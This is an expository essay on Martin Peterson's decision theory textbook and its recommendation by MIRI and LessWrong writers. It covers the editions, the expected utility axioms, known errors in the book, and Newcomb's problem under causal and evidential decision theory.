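# Martin Peterson's "An Introduction to Decision Theory" and its use in AI decision theory

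## The book and how AI researchers came to recommend it

*An Introduction to Decision Theory* is a philosophy textbook about rational choice by Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University. Cambridge University Press published it in 2009, in a series of introductions to philosophy, and released a second edition in 2017. The book focuses mainly on the foundations of the subject, but Peterson also wrote it for economists, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, recommended it to newcomers who wanted to follow their work on how an ideal artificial agent should make decisions.

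The book is mainly about normative decision theory, the study of what a rational agent ought to choose. Peterson leaves descriptive decision theory, which grew out of experimental psychology and studies how people actually choose, to the last of his fourteen chapters. The earlier chapters start with the basic way of writing down a decision, then cover utility, probability, the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, game theory (choices whose results depend on what others choose), and social choice theory (choices that a group makes together).

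The book assumes no mathematical skills. Peterson explains most technical points twice, once in plain words and once formally, and puts most of the technical results in twenty boxes that readers can skip. He includes over 140 exercises with solutions, and promises that he did not leave any proofs as exercises just to avoid writing them out.

About forty of those exercises were new in 2017. According to the preface to that edition, Peterson also added a chapter on risk aversion, about ten pages on the St. Petersburg and Pasadena paradoxes of expected utility, and new examples for Newcomb's problem, the puzzle at the centre of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. He extended the discussions of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, and merged the chapters on pragmatic arguments and Bayesian decision theory. Because of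 the merger, chapter numbers in older citations may not match the 2017 edition. LessWrong writers quote chapter 10 of the 2009 edition on Bayesian decision theory, but that material is in chapter 8 of the 2017 edition, where chapter 10 covers risk aversion. The publisher's bookshop was still selling the 2017 edition in July 2026, and no third edition seems to have appeared.

### The basic vocabulary

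Peterson opens with Columbus on the Canary Islands in September 1492, deciding whether to sail west or stay. The outcome of sailing depended on the state of the world, which Columbus did not know. He put the distance to East India at 2,300 miles, but it is about 12,200. If he was right, sailing would make him rich and famous. If some other land lay in the way, he would be famous but not rich, and if there was no land, he would die at sea. Staying would change nothing in any of the three states. These two acts and three states give six outcomes, which can be set out in a table called a decision matrix. Only one of the six came about, but Peterson argues that all six bear on whether Columbus chose rationally.

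The matrix does not yet include how likely each state is. Peterson calls a choice a decision under risk when the agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and a decision under ignorance when those probabilities are unknown or do not exist. Heart transplants have been decisions of both kinds. In 1967 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard offered the first human heart transplant to Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart disease. Nobody could put a meaningful number on the chance of success. Washkansky could still decide easily because operating dominated not operating, meaning that it could not leave him worse off and might leave him better off.

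Surgeons have since done thousands of transplants, and the same choice is now one under risk. Peterson gives survival figures for four groups of patients, and for simplicity supposes that a patient's genes settle the group:

| Share of patients | Average survival with a transplant | Average survival without one |
|---|---|---|
| 71.2% | 14.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 13.9% | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 7.8% | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
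| 7.1% | 18 days (0.05 years) | 1.5 years |

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The expected value of the operation is about 11 years, and that of refusing it is 1.5. A patient who goes by expected value therefore has the operation, even though one patient in fourteen dies within weeks. Dominance no longer settles the choice, because the patients who die that soon would have done better to refuse.

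Years of life, like money, may be a poor measure of what an agent cares about, so decision theorists usually work with utility, a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Expected utility is the same weighted sum with utilities in place of years. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong introduction to the field by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, gives an example. An even chance of winning $3 million is worth $1.5 million on average, which is more than a sure $1 million. But suppose that for someone with no money, $1 million is worth 1,000 units of utility and $3 million only 1,500. Then the sure million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble has one of 750. It is harder to explain why a rational agent should maximize expected utility at all, and Peterson has his own argument for doing so.

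He also separates rational decisions from right ones. He calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as any other possible outcome, and rational if the agent does what it has most reason to do at the moment of choosing. In November 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army at Narva with 8,000 men against roughly ten times as many. The attack was irrational, because it was almost certain to fail and the Swedes had little to gain from winning. But it was right, because a blizzard blinded the Russians and the Swedes won in under two hours. Decision theorists mostly care about rationality, because an agent can assess it with the information it has, but often cannot know which act is right until afterwards, if at all.

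This kind of rationality is instrumental. The agent already has its aims, and the theory concerns how to pursue them. Peterson mentions an objection from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that counting the blades of grass on a courthouse lawn is not important enough to be a rational aim. Peterson replies that perhaps people should be free to decide for themselves what matters. Most of decision theory proceeds as if he were right, and so does the AI work discussed below, which takes the agent's preferences as given.

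The terms causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) also come up throughout the AI literature. Under CDT, an agent chooses the act it expects to cause the best results, while under EDT, it chooses the act that, taken as evidence, makes good results most probable.

### From a list of textbooks to MIRI's research guide

The LessWrong recommendation goes back to *The best textbooks on every subject* (Muehlhauser, 2011), which asked readers to name the best textbook in any field they knew, provided that they had read at least two others and could explain why theirs was better. Muehlhauser wanted advice on several fields, including decision theory, but later recommended Peterson himself, over Michael Resnik's *Choices* and Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*. He thought Peterson's explanations were clearer and more up to date. Resnik's book is from 1987 and Luce and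 Raiffa's is from the 1950s. His main criticism was that Peterson ignores the work on decision theory in computer science and Bayesian statistics, which the other two books also skip.

Muehlhauser, who favored the book, was about to become influential. MIRI's board asked him in 2011 to run the institute, as he recalled in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), and he did so until he left in June 2015 for GiveWell, which evaluates charities. By January 2013, while running MIRI, he had asked LessWrong's decision theorists in *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* what they thought of Peterson's own axioms for expected utility. During his time there he also used Peterson's work in the FAQ he wrote with crazy88, a LessWrong user.

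Muehlhauser and crazy88 say their FAQ draws heavily on Resnik and Peterson. They quote Peterson's account of Narva and his definitions of risk and ignorance. They also borrow his examples of a homeowner weighing fire insurance, a diner who does not know whether the chef can cook monkfish, and a traveller wondering whether to pack an umbrella.

The terms differ, however, which is easy to miss because the FAQ quotes Peterson's definitions just before departing from them.

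| | Peterson | *Decision Theory FAQ* |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes have probabilities | decision under risk | decision under uncertainty |
| Outcomes lack probabilities | decision under ignorance | decision under ignorance |

Peterson uses "uncertainty" to mean either ignorance alone or ignorance and risk together. The FAQ uses it to mean nearly the opposite of ignorance, and reserves "risk" for questions about utility. The criteria also differ, since Peterson asks whether the agent *knows* the probabilities, while Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask whether the agent *assigns* them. A Bayesian holds that a rational agent always has some degree of belief in every possibility, and so will assign probabilities even to the outcomes of the first heart transplant. On the FAQ's definition, such an agent never faces a decision under ignorance.

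One old way to assign those probabilities is to treat states as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Peterson's traveller example shows that the result then depends on how the states are described. If the states are "rain" and "no rain", each gets a probability of one half. If they are "heavy rain", "moderate rain" and "no rain", each gets one third, so the probability of a dry day falls even though the traveller has learned nothing new about the weather. A reader who moves from the book to LessWrong should therefore not assume that the Bayesian step needs no justification.

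Peterson's examples feature kings, patients and sailors, but the FAQ defines normative decision theory as the study of what an ideal agent would choose, meaning one that is perfectly rational and has infinite computing power. MIRI's researchers were interested in this idealized agent.

In late 2014 Nate Soares, who would succeed Muehlhauser as director, compiled a reading list for people who wanted to do MIRI's kind of research. In *Taking the reins at MIRI* (2015), he counted the list among the work of his first year at MIRI. The decision theory section began with either Peterson's book or the FAQ, each of which would introduce the field "in broad strokes". It then listed papers and blog posts on the newer theories that MIRI favoured. The current version, Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, lists the book first, then the FAQ as a quicker survey with more on problems like Newcomb's.

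Soares recommended learning the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from Wikipedia or, failing that, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's original book. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Soares wrote that MIRI used this idea in all its active research. Peterson's book has a section of about a dozen pages on the theorem. Soares did not say why he passed over it, but the choice suggests that he valued the book more as an overview of the field than as a source for the mathematics.

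It is a little surprising that the list included a philosophy textbook, because Soares said in the discussion under *MIRI research guide*, the LessWrong post of the list, that he had included only what was "directly necessary" for understanding MIRI's active research. At first that left out the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. One commenter, who was trying to build a general AI at home, found this absurd. The commenter argued that advanced decision theory takes far too much computation to run, so real systems will replace it with rules of thumb, and further theory is close to useless. Soares replied that in 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess on an impossibly fast computer. It took about another half century to build a machine that beat Garry Kasparov, but Soares thought that anyone who tried to write a champion program before understanding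 the ideal case would have struggled. Another commenter, Kaj, pointed out that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess. If practical work showed that the von Neumann–Morgenstern picture was the wrong way to think about decisions, Kaj argued, years of theory built on it might be wasted. Soares took this worry fairly seriously and put the chance that the picture would prove inadequate at around 15 percent.

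The exchange helps explain why AI researchers recommend Peterson's book, even though Muehlhauser had faulted it for leaving out computer science. That omission matters much less to someone who wants to know what an ideal agent would do before asking what a real one can compute.

But the ideal agent raises a difficulty that is easy to miss in a decision matrix. Soares illustrates it with a toy program, called the universe, that contains a smaller program, the agent. The agent chooses among the outputs One, Two and Three. Its goal is the outcome "high", and it outputs Two because it predicts that Two leads there. Two actually leads to "medium", and Three would have led to "high". Three seems obviously the best action, but the agent is a fixed piece of code that can only output Two, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had output Three. In the Columbus example,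 one simply fills in the row for staying at home. Soares wanted a theory of how to fill in such a row when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, and he did not think anyone had one.

The guide still listed the book in January 2026, but this is limited evidence of MIRI's current opinion. According to a 2019 note at the top of the page, the guide has had only light updates since 2015. The note directs newcomers to other material, including "Embedded Agency", MIRI's later introduction to its theoretical work, and a 2022 note adds further alternatives. A Goodreads reviewer named Pablo wrote in 2017 that he had picked up the book because it was in MIRI's guide. He had expected something more practical and found the chapters on preferences and utility dull, but the chapter on causal and evidential decision theory persuaded him that Newcomb's problem was more than a useless curiosity.

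In the preface to the second edition, Peterson thanks Muehlhauser and eight other people for helpful feedback. He does not mention MIRI or say what the feedback was, so there is no basis for crediting the institute with any particular change, including the new Newcomb examples.

Academic philosophers treat the book as an ordinary introductory text. *Reading Notes*, a student's chapter summaries for a university philosophy course, follows it section by section, and a Polish philosophy journal published a review of the second edition, *Wznowienie filozoficznego wprowadzenia do teorii decyzji* (2018). In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book-length defence of EDT, the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed (2014) lists it among many excellent introductions and places it at "a mathematically elementary level", below Gilboa and Kreps and well below Fishburn. His assessment seems a fair guide to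 how well the book prepares a reader for MIRI's list, where the decision theory section soon moves on to provability logic, the mathematics of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

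## How the book argues for maximizing expected utility

A common argument for maximizing expected utility relies on the law of large numbers. If an agent faces the same choice again and again, always picking the act with the highest expected utility will almost certainly leave it better off than picking any other act. One of two problems Peterson raises with this argument in chapter 4 is that nobody faces the same choice forever. Keynes made this point when he remarked that in the long run we are all dead, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask why agents should care what would happen under a condition they know will never hold.

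The other problem is gambler's ruin. If two people with $100 each bet $1 at a time on a fair coin, one of them will eventually go broke, after 10,000 flips on average, and be unable to keep betting to recover. Better odds don't necessarily help. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything on each flip of a coin that triples the money on heads and loses it all on tails, because each flip turns $1 into $1.50 on average. But the chance of having anything left after ten flips is 1 in 1,024.

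Peterson looks for an argument that works for a single choice. The book gives two, both based on axioms. The direct approach uses the probabilities and utilities of outcomes to determine which acts to prefer. The indirect approach uses preferences among risky acts to determine the utilities.

### Starting from outcomes

The direct approach is Peterson's own. Its four axioms, as summarized in *Reading Notes*, are roughly these:

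- Equal outcomes: if every outcome of an act has utility *u*, the act has utility *u*.
- Dominance: if one act is certain to lead to better outcomes than another, it has the higher utility.
- Splitting: any decision can be rewritten as one with equally probable states, without changing the utility of any act.
- Trade-off: if two outcomes are equally probable and the better one gets slightly worse, some gain in the other makes up for the loss.

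Take an act with a one in four chance of 10 units of utility and a three in four chance of 2. Splitting turns this into four equally probable states, and trade-offs then even them out:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original act | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After one trade | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After two trades | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| After three trades | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row has a utility of 4 by the equal outcomes axiom. None of the trades changed the act's utility, so the original act also has a utility of 4, which is its expected utility (a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 2).

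Each trade moves exactly two units, but the trade-off axiom guarantees only that *some* gain will make up for the loss. By dominance, that gain must also be two units. Suppose it took a gain of 3 to make up for a loss of 2. Then one could take 2 from the first state and add 3 to the second, then take 2 from the second and add 3 to the first. Neither step should change the utility of the act, but both outcomes are now one unit better, so by dominance the act must have improved. If a gain of less than 2 were enough, the same two steps would make both outcomes, and therefore the act, worse.

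This only works if the same gain is enough wherever the two outcomes start, which is why a risk-averse reader should reject the trade-off axiom. Risk aversion here means preferring 4 units of utility for certain to an even chance of 6 or 2, not ordinary caution about money, which the utilities already take into account. A risk-averse reader wants more than two extra units on the good outcome in return for losing two on the bad one, and may want still more as the gap widens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. The trade-off axiom also fails for an agent whose utility has an upper limit, because an outcome already at the maximum can't be improved.

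A commenter under *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* suspected that the axiom was circular, since it lets one move utility between outcomes as long as the total stays the same. That seems half right. The axiom doesn't mention totals, which enter the argument only through dominance, but little remains to be proved once a reader accepts that the same compensation always works.

Like Peterson's book, Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* starts from outcomes and takes probabilities and utilities as given. It treats dominance as the most basic requirement on preference, then adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between acts. Neither approach explains where a utility like 10 comes from.

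### Starting from preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did explain this, and Peterson presents their theory in chapter 5. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The ranking has to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
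- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with chance *p* of A and otherwise C.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 illustrate independence with fruit and cholera. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange should also prefer a 55% chance of an apple and a 45% chance of cholera to a 55% chance of an orange and a 45% chance of cholera. The cholera is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

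Continuity lets us derive numerical utilities from preferences. In the FAQ's example of the person with no money, $1 million was worth 1,000 units of utility and $3 million was worth 1,500. To derive such figures, we can set the utility of $3 million at 1 and the utility of $0 at 0, then find the chance of $3 million, with nothing otherwise, that the person considers exactly as good as a sure $1 million. If that chance is two thirds, $1 million has a utility of two thirds, which matches the ratio of 1,000 to 1,500.

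Suppose the same person is offered a coin flip for $1 million or nothing. By independence, we can replace the $1 million with the equally good two-thirds chance of $3 million. The coin flip is then as good as a one-third chance of $3 million, so its utility is one third. This is half the utility of $1 million, which matches the expected utility formula.

The theorem generalizes this. If preferences meet the four conditions, there is a utility function that assigns higher numbers to preferred lotteries and assigns each lottery a number equal to its expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives computer-checked proofs of the theorem, so the remaining doubt is about whether a rational agent has to meet the conditions.

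Continuity can look wrong when one of the outcomes is death. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare keeping what one has with a gamble between $1 million and dying. Most people would refuse at even odds, but continuity requires that some probability of winning, perhaps 99.9999%, would make them indifferent. Someone who would refuse at any odds short of certainty violates the axiom, and would also have trouble justifying crossing a road to pick up the money, because crossing carries a small risk of death.

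### Peterson's complaint about action guidance

Peterson has another objection to the indirect approach, which would apply even if every axiom were true. Before the agent can use the theorem, it needs preferences among risky acts, including the one it is deliberating about, so it must already know what it prefers to do. The theorem only shows that the agent's choices look *as if* it had calculated expected utilities.

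In the first edition, Peterson imagines a forty-year-old woman who wants advice on whether to divorce her husband. Under the indirect approach, she should work out her preferences over a huge set of risky acts, including the divorce, and check that those preferences are consistent. If they are, she can do whatever she likes, regardless of what she believes and wants. Under the direct approach, she should put numbers on her beliefs and desires and then calculate. Peterson still discusses action guidance in the 2017 edition, in the chapters on utility and Bayesian decision theory.

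Defenders of the indirect approach can reply that it fills gaps in an agent's preferences. The person in the money example may never have thought about the coin flip, but one stated preference was enough to settle its value. Peterson answers that an agent may have too few preferences to start from, and that the theorem gives the agent no reason to keep the ones it has. I think the defenders' reply works for someone who is sure about simple gambles and unsure about a complicated one. It helps much less with the woman considering divorce, because she is unsure about the preferences she would have to start from.

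His 2008 book, *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory*, develops the direct approach at length. Despite the title, Peterson keeps Bayesian probability and rejects only the order in which Bayesians derive things. Peterson also suggests deriving utilities from the agent's uncertainty about its own choices. For example, if you think you have a two-thirds chance of ordering salmon and a one-third chance of ordering tuna, salmon has twice the utility of tuna for you.

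But this fails when you are sure what you would choose, as almost everyone is between $20 and $30. Peterson avoids this problem by adding a third item, a photo of his dead cat Carla. He supposes a one in four chance that he would take $20 over the photo, and an even chance that he would take $30 over it. If the photo has a utility of 1, then $20 has a utility of one third and $30 a utility of 1. A commenter on *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* pointed out that, by the same rule, Peterson should have a one in four chance of choosing $20 over $30, even though he started out certain of choosing $30.

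Another commenter tried to fix the method by applying it only to the probabilities an agent holds before working out its preferences. This removes the contradiction but requires that people were once unsure whether they preferred $20 or $30, which is hard to believe. A third commenter doubted that the direct approach would be more useful for a friendly AI, one built to act on human values, because people's preferences among acts seem easier to observe than their utilities for outcomes. Muehlhauser replied that he had been thinking of advice for humans.

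### Testing the axioms

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Peterson imagines someone who prefers novel *x* to novel *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. This person starts with *z*, swaps it for *y*, swaps *y* for *x*, and then pays one cent to swap *x* for *z*. The person now has the original novel back but is one cent poorer. Repeating this a billion times would lose the person ten million dollars.

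The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that the simple version of this argument has a serious flaw and has to be spelled out as a sequence of choices. Suppose the reader of novels knows which three offers are coming. Once they hold *x*, they will pay the cent for *z*, so accepting *x* means ending up with *z* and one cent less. They like *y* better than that, so they keep *y* and lose nothing. This money pump therefore works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, though philosophers have designed more elaborate ones to exploit agents who do.

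Completeness is harder to defend. It requires a rational agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them, even when the options are an amount of money and an amount of human welfare. The small improvement argument suggests that rationality doesn't require this. Suppose you prefer neither of two jobs to the other. If you were indifferent, an extra $10 a year on one of them would make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you weren't indifferent, and the jobs are incomparable for you.

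There is a money pump for this case too. You start with the job with the extra $10, swap it for the incomparable one, and then swap that for the first job without the $10, which you consider worse than what you started with. But the pump only works if you are willing to swap incomparable things, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 cite a 2005 result by Michael Mandler showing that even a willing agent can avoid it if its choices may depend on its earlier ones. Here you would only need to remember that you once had the extra $10 and refuse the last swap. I find this convincing, and it makes completeness look much less secure than transitivity.

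The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to independence. In the FAQ's version, people first choose between $24,000 for certain (1A) and a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000 (1B). They then choose between a 34% chance of $24,000 (2A) and a 33% chance of $27,000 (2B). Many people pick 1A and 2B.

No utility function allows both. Set the utility of nothing at zero and write *u* for the utility of each prize. Preferring 1A means that *u*($24,000) is greater than 33/34 × *u*($27,000), or:

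34 × *u*($24,000) > 33 × *u*($27,000)

Preferring 2B means that 0.33 × *u*($27,000) is greater than 0.34 × *u*($24,000), or:

33 × *u*($27,000) > 34 × *u*($24,000)

Both choices depend on the same comparison, and people answer it in opposite ways.

Peterson takes this seriously. He notes that many people who have thought very hard about the example still feel that their choices are rational, which suggests that something is wrong with the expected utility principle. But he also gives the reply of the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought the mistake lay in the choices. Savage argued that agents should ignore any state in which both acts have the same result. One can see this by turning the gambles into numbered tickets:

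| Ticket drawn | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,000 | nothing |
| 2–34 | $24,000 | $27,000 |
| 35–100 (second choice only) | nothing | nothing |

The first choice uses only tickets 1 to 34. The second adds 66 tickets that pay nothing under either option, and it is hard to see why they should change anyone's preference. But someone who chooses 1A and 2B can answer that certainty is valuable in itself and that the extra tickets remove it. Savage's reply shows that this person has to give up the principle that tickets with the same payoff under both options should not affect the choice, but it does not show that they are irrational.

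The direct approach has the same problem. Peterson's four axioms don't include independence, but they still lead to expected utility, so someone who insists on 1A and 2B has to reject one of the axioms, most likely the trade-off axiom.

### Errors in the formal parts

The book contains a lot of mistakes, which matters for readers who want to check the proofs. Piotr Lipski describes three from the second edition in *Wznowienie filozoficznego wprowadzenia do teorii decyzji*.

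The first concerns interval scales, the kind that utility requires. Peterson requires *every* other order-preserving function to be a linear transformation of the original. No scale meets this condition. For positive numbers, *x* and the square root of *x* put everything in the same order, but neither is a linear transformation of the other. Lipski thinks this is fairly harmless, because the surrounding text makes clear that Peterson meant only transformations that also preserve relative differences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is unaffected.

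The formal version of the money pump, which is supposed to support transitivity, has a worse problem. Its proof assumes that preferences are transitive and derives a contradiction, so if anything it counts against the axiom. The story of the three novels doesn't depend on this proof, so the error doesn't weaken it, but the box doesn't make it rigorous either.

Lipski's most serious example is the proof of the minimax theorem in the game theory chapter. According to the theorem, every two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. Peterson considers games where the first player's payoffs are *a* and *d* in the top row and *c* and *b* in the bottom row, with *a* > *c*, *b* > *c* and *b* > *d*. He claims that such games have no equilibrium unless the players randomize. Lipski's counterexample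 has 2 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 4 in the bottom row. The top row and left column are an equilibrium, and Peterson's formula gives a probability of 1.5 for the first player choosing the top row. Adding the condition *a* > *d* would rule out this case. Von Neumann proved the theorem long ago, and the argument for expected utility doesn't use it.

Lipski adds that Ben Eggleston had pointed out many errors when reviewing the first edition for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The second edition repeated most of them and introduced new ones, and Peterson's online list of corrections is far from complete. Lipski could not recommend the book to students working alone, though he thought it could be a good choice for readers who watch for errors. That seems right to me, because a beginner can trust the explanations in words much more than the boxes.

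### Must capable AI agents satisfy the axioms?

Soares's guide treats the von Neumann–Morgenstern picture as basic to MIRI's work. One argument for applying it to AI is that a capable agent would not let anyone exploit it, so its preferences would come to satisfy the axioms. This argument is weakest for completeness, since an agent that remembers its past choices can avoid exploitation without complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers should stop assuming completeness for the humans whom AI systems are meant to help. Developers usually collect preference data by making people pick one of two answers, with no way to say that the two are incomparable, and this can make a fully rational person look irrational. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026)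 calls completeness "highly artificial" and quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept even as an ideal. The paper replaces the single utility function with a family of them. In the usual version of this idea, an agent prefers one act to another only when every function in the family ranks it higher. Such an agent can still be capable and hard to exploit, so I don't think capability alone gives an AI complete preferences. Training might, if the people who provide the data can never decline to compare.

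## Newcomb's problem and the choice between causal and evidential theory

The probabilities in an expected utility calculation can depend on the act, as when studying makes a student more likely to pass an exam. An act can also be evidence of something it doesn't cause, and philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should count in the calculation. Chapter 9 of the 2017 edition covers this disagreement. Judging by the index, Peterson starts with Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory, then moves to a counterexample by the philosopher Andy Egan, evidential decision theory, Ahmed's work, the probabilities of one's own choices, a puzzle about meeting Death in Damascus, and finally Richard Jeffrey, who founded evidential decision theory.

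### Two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected you to take both. In *Causal vs. evidential decision theory* (Donovan, 2016), a set of course slides that follows Peterson's first edition, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

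| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates, because it pays $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box contains the million. But someone who takes only the opaque box has a 99% chance of finding the million there, while someone who takes both has a 1% chance. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, taking one box has an expected utility of 990,000 and taking both has an expected utility of 11,000. Dominance and expected utility maximization, two of the most basic principles in the book, therefore seem to conflict. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but about half favored taking one box and about half favored taking both.

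Muehlhauser and crazy88 illustrate a known limit of dominance with a coat thief. Whether or not the police charge you, you are better off with the coat, so stealing it dominates. The reasoning fails because stealing makes a charge more likely. Peterson rules out such tables in chapter 2 by requiring that the states not depend causally on the acts. The table above meets this condition, since nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

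The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole dispute to the kind of independence one asks for. The alternative to causal independence is probabilistic independence, which means that learning which act you chose wouldn't change the probabilities of the states. The table above fails this test, but another table for the same problem passes it:

| | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) |
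|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In this table neither act dominates, and the ordinary sum again gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. But the states depend causally on the act. If the box is already full, taking both makes the prediction wrong and taking one makes it right. A reader who accepted Peterson's condition in chapter 2, that states must not depend causally on acts, has therefore already ruled out the table that favours taking one box, probably without noticing.

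### The two formulas

The dispute can also be put as a choice between two formulas. In both, *u* is the utility of doing act A in state S, and the sum runs over all the states:

- EDT: add up P(S | A) × *u*(A and S)
- CDT: add up P(A → S) × *u*(A and S)

P(S | A) is the probability of state S given that the agent does A. A → S means "if the agent were to do A, S would be the case". In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box would be full if the agent were to take only that box equals the probability that it is full, and the same is true for taking both boxes.

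Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*). Taking one box is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Under CDT, let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

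Donovan writes the evidential probability as P(A → S | A), which is equivalent to the usual P(S | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces CDT's formula to Robert Stalnaker, who held that A → S is true if S holds in the nearest possible world where the agent does A. If the agent does A, the nearest such world is the actual one, so A → S is true exactly when S is.

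Those who take both boxes sometimes appeal to an imaginary friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, the friend will want you to take both boxes. You know this advice without hearing it, so it seems perverse to ignore it. Unlike at Narva, where nobody could know beforehand which decision would turn out right, here you know that taking both boxes will, yet under EDT you should still take only the opaque box.

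An evidential agent would even pay not to look inside the boxes before choosing. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. It therefore expects about 11,000 if it looks first and 990,000 if it chooses without looking. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) called this kind of policy irrational because it amounts to "managing the news" about things the agent can't control.

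Evidential theorists mostly reply that people who take one box end up richer, an argument that also motivates the newer theories discussed below. They argue further that a theory of choice is better founded if it can do without causation, because philosophers still disagree about what causation is, while probabilistic independence has an exact definition. Defenders of CDT answer that a theory of choice needs causation because agents want to bring about good results, not just receive signs of them.

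### Prisoners and gum chewers

More ordinary choices can have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Peterson's index also lists the problem on page 241, in the chapter 11 section on the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, the police separate two suspects and offer each the same deal. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves eight years. Each suspect therefore spends less time in prison by confessing, whatever the other does.

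Now suppose the two suspects think so much alike that each is 80% confident the other will make the same choice. Under EDT, a suspect who confesses expects 4 years (80% of 5), and one who stays silent expects 2.4 (80% of 1 plus 20% of 8). A suspect who follows EDT therefore stays silent, as they would at any confidence above two thirds. A suspect who follows CDT confesses, because their choice cannot affect the other's, just as a choice in Newcomb's problem cannot affect the contents of the opaque box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published the first full statement of CDT in 1978, noticed this connection between the two problems, as did Lewis.

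Medical cases are the standard objection to EDT. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. Under EDT, even people who believed this should have given up smoking, because smoking would still have been evidence that they had the gene.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 borrow a cleaner example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, though the gum itself protects against abscesses:

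| Deaths from abscesses | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

The FAQ also puts deaths among abstainers at 10% overall, which doesn't fit a table where at least 11% of them die. Suppose instead that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers have the gene. Then:

- Chewing: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- Abstaining: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

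An agent who follows EDT and knows only these figures gives up gum. But chewing lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for people without it, so an agent who follows CDT chews.

In Peterson's own version, in the first edition, a gene causes both a miserable life and the desire to read section 9.2 of the book. Students who read the section will pass their exam and students who stop at 9.1 will fail it, whether or not they have the gene. One reader, in *Decision Theory Notes* (2017), adds that 99% of students on the course have the gene. EDT's recommendation depends on how much rarer the gene is among students who stop, which can't be worked out from that figure alone.

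The same reader saw that whether stopping is evidence of not having the gene depends on what the gene causes. If it causes only the desire to read, a student who feels the desire already has evidence of the gene, and resisting the desire doesn't remove that evidence. If it causes the final decision, including any decision to resist, then stopping is evidence of not having the gene.

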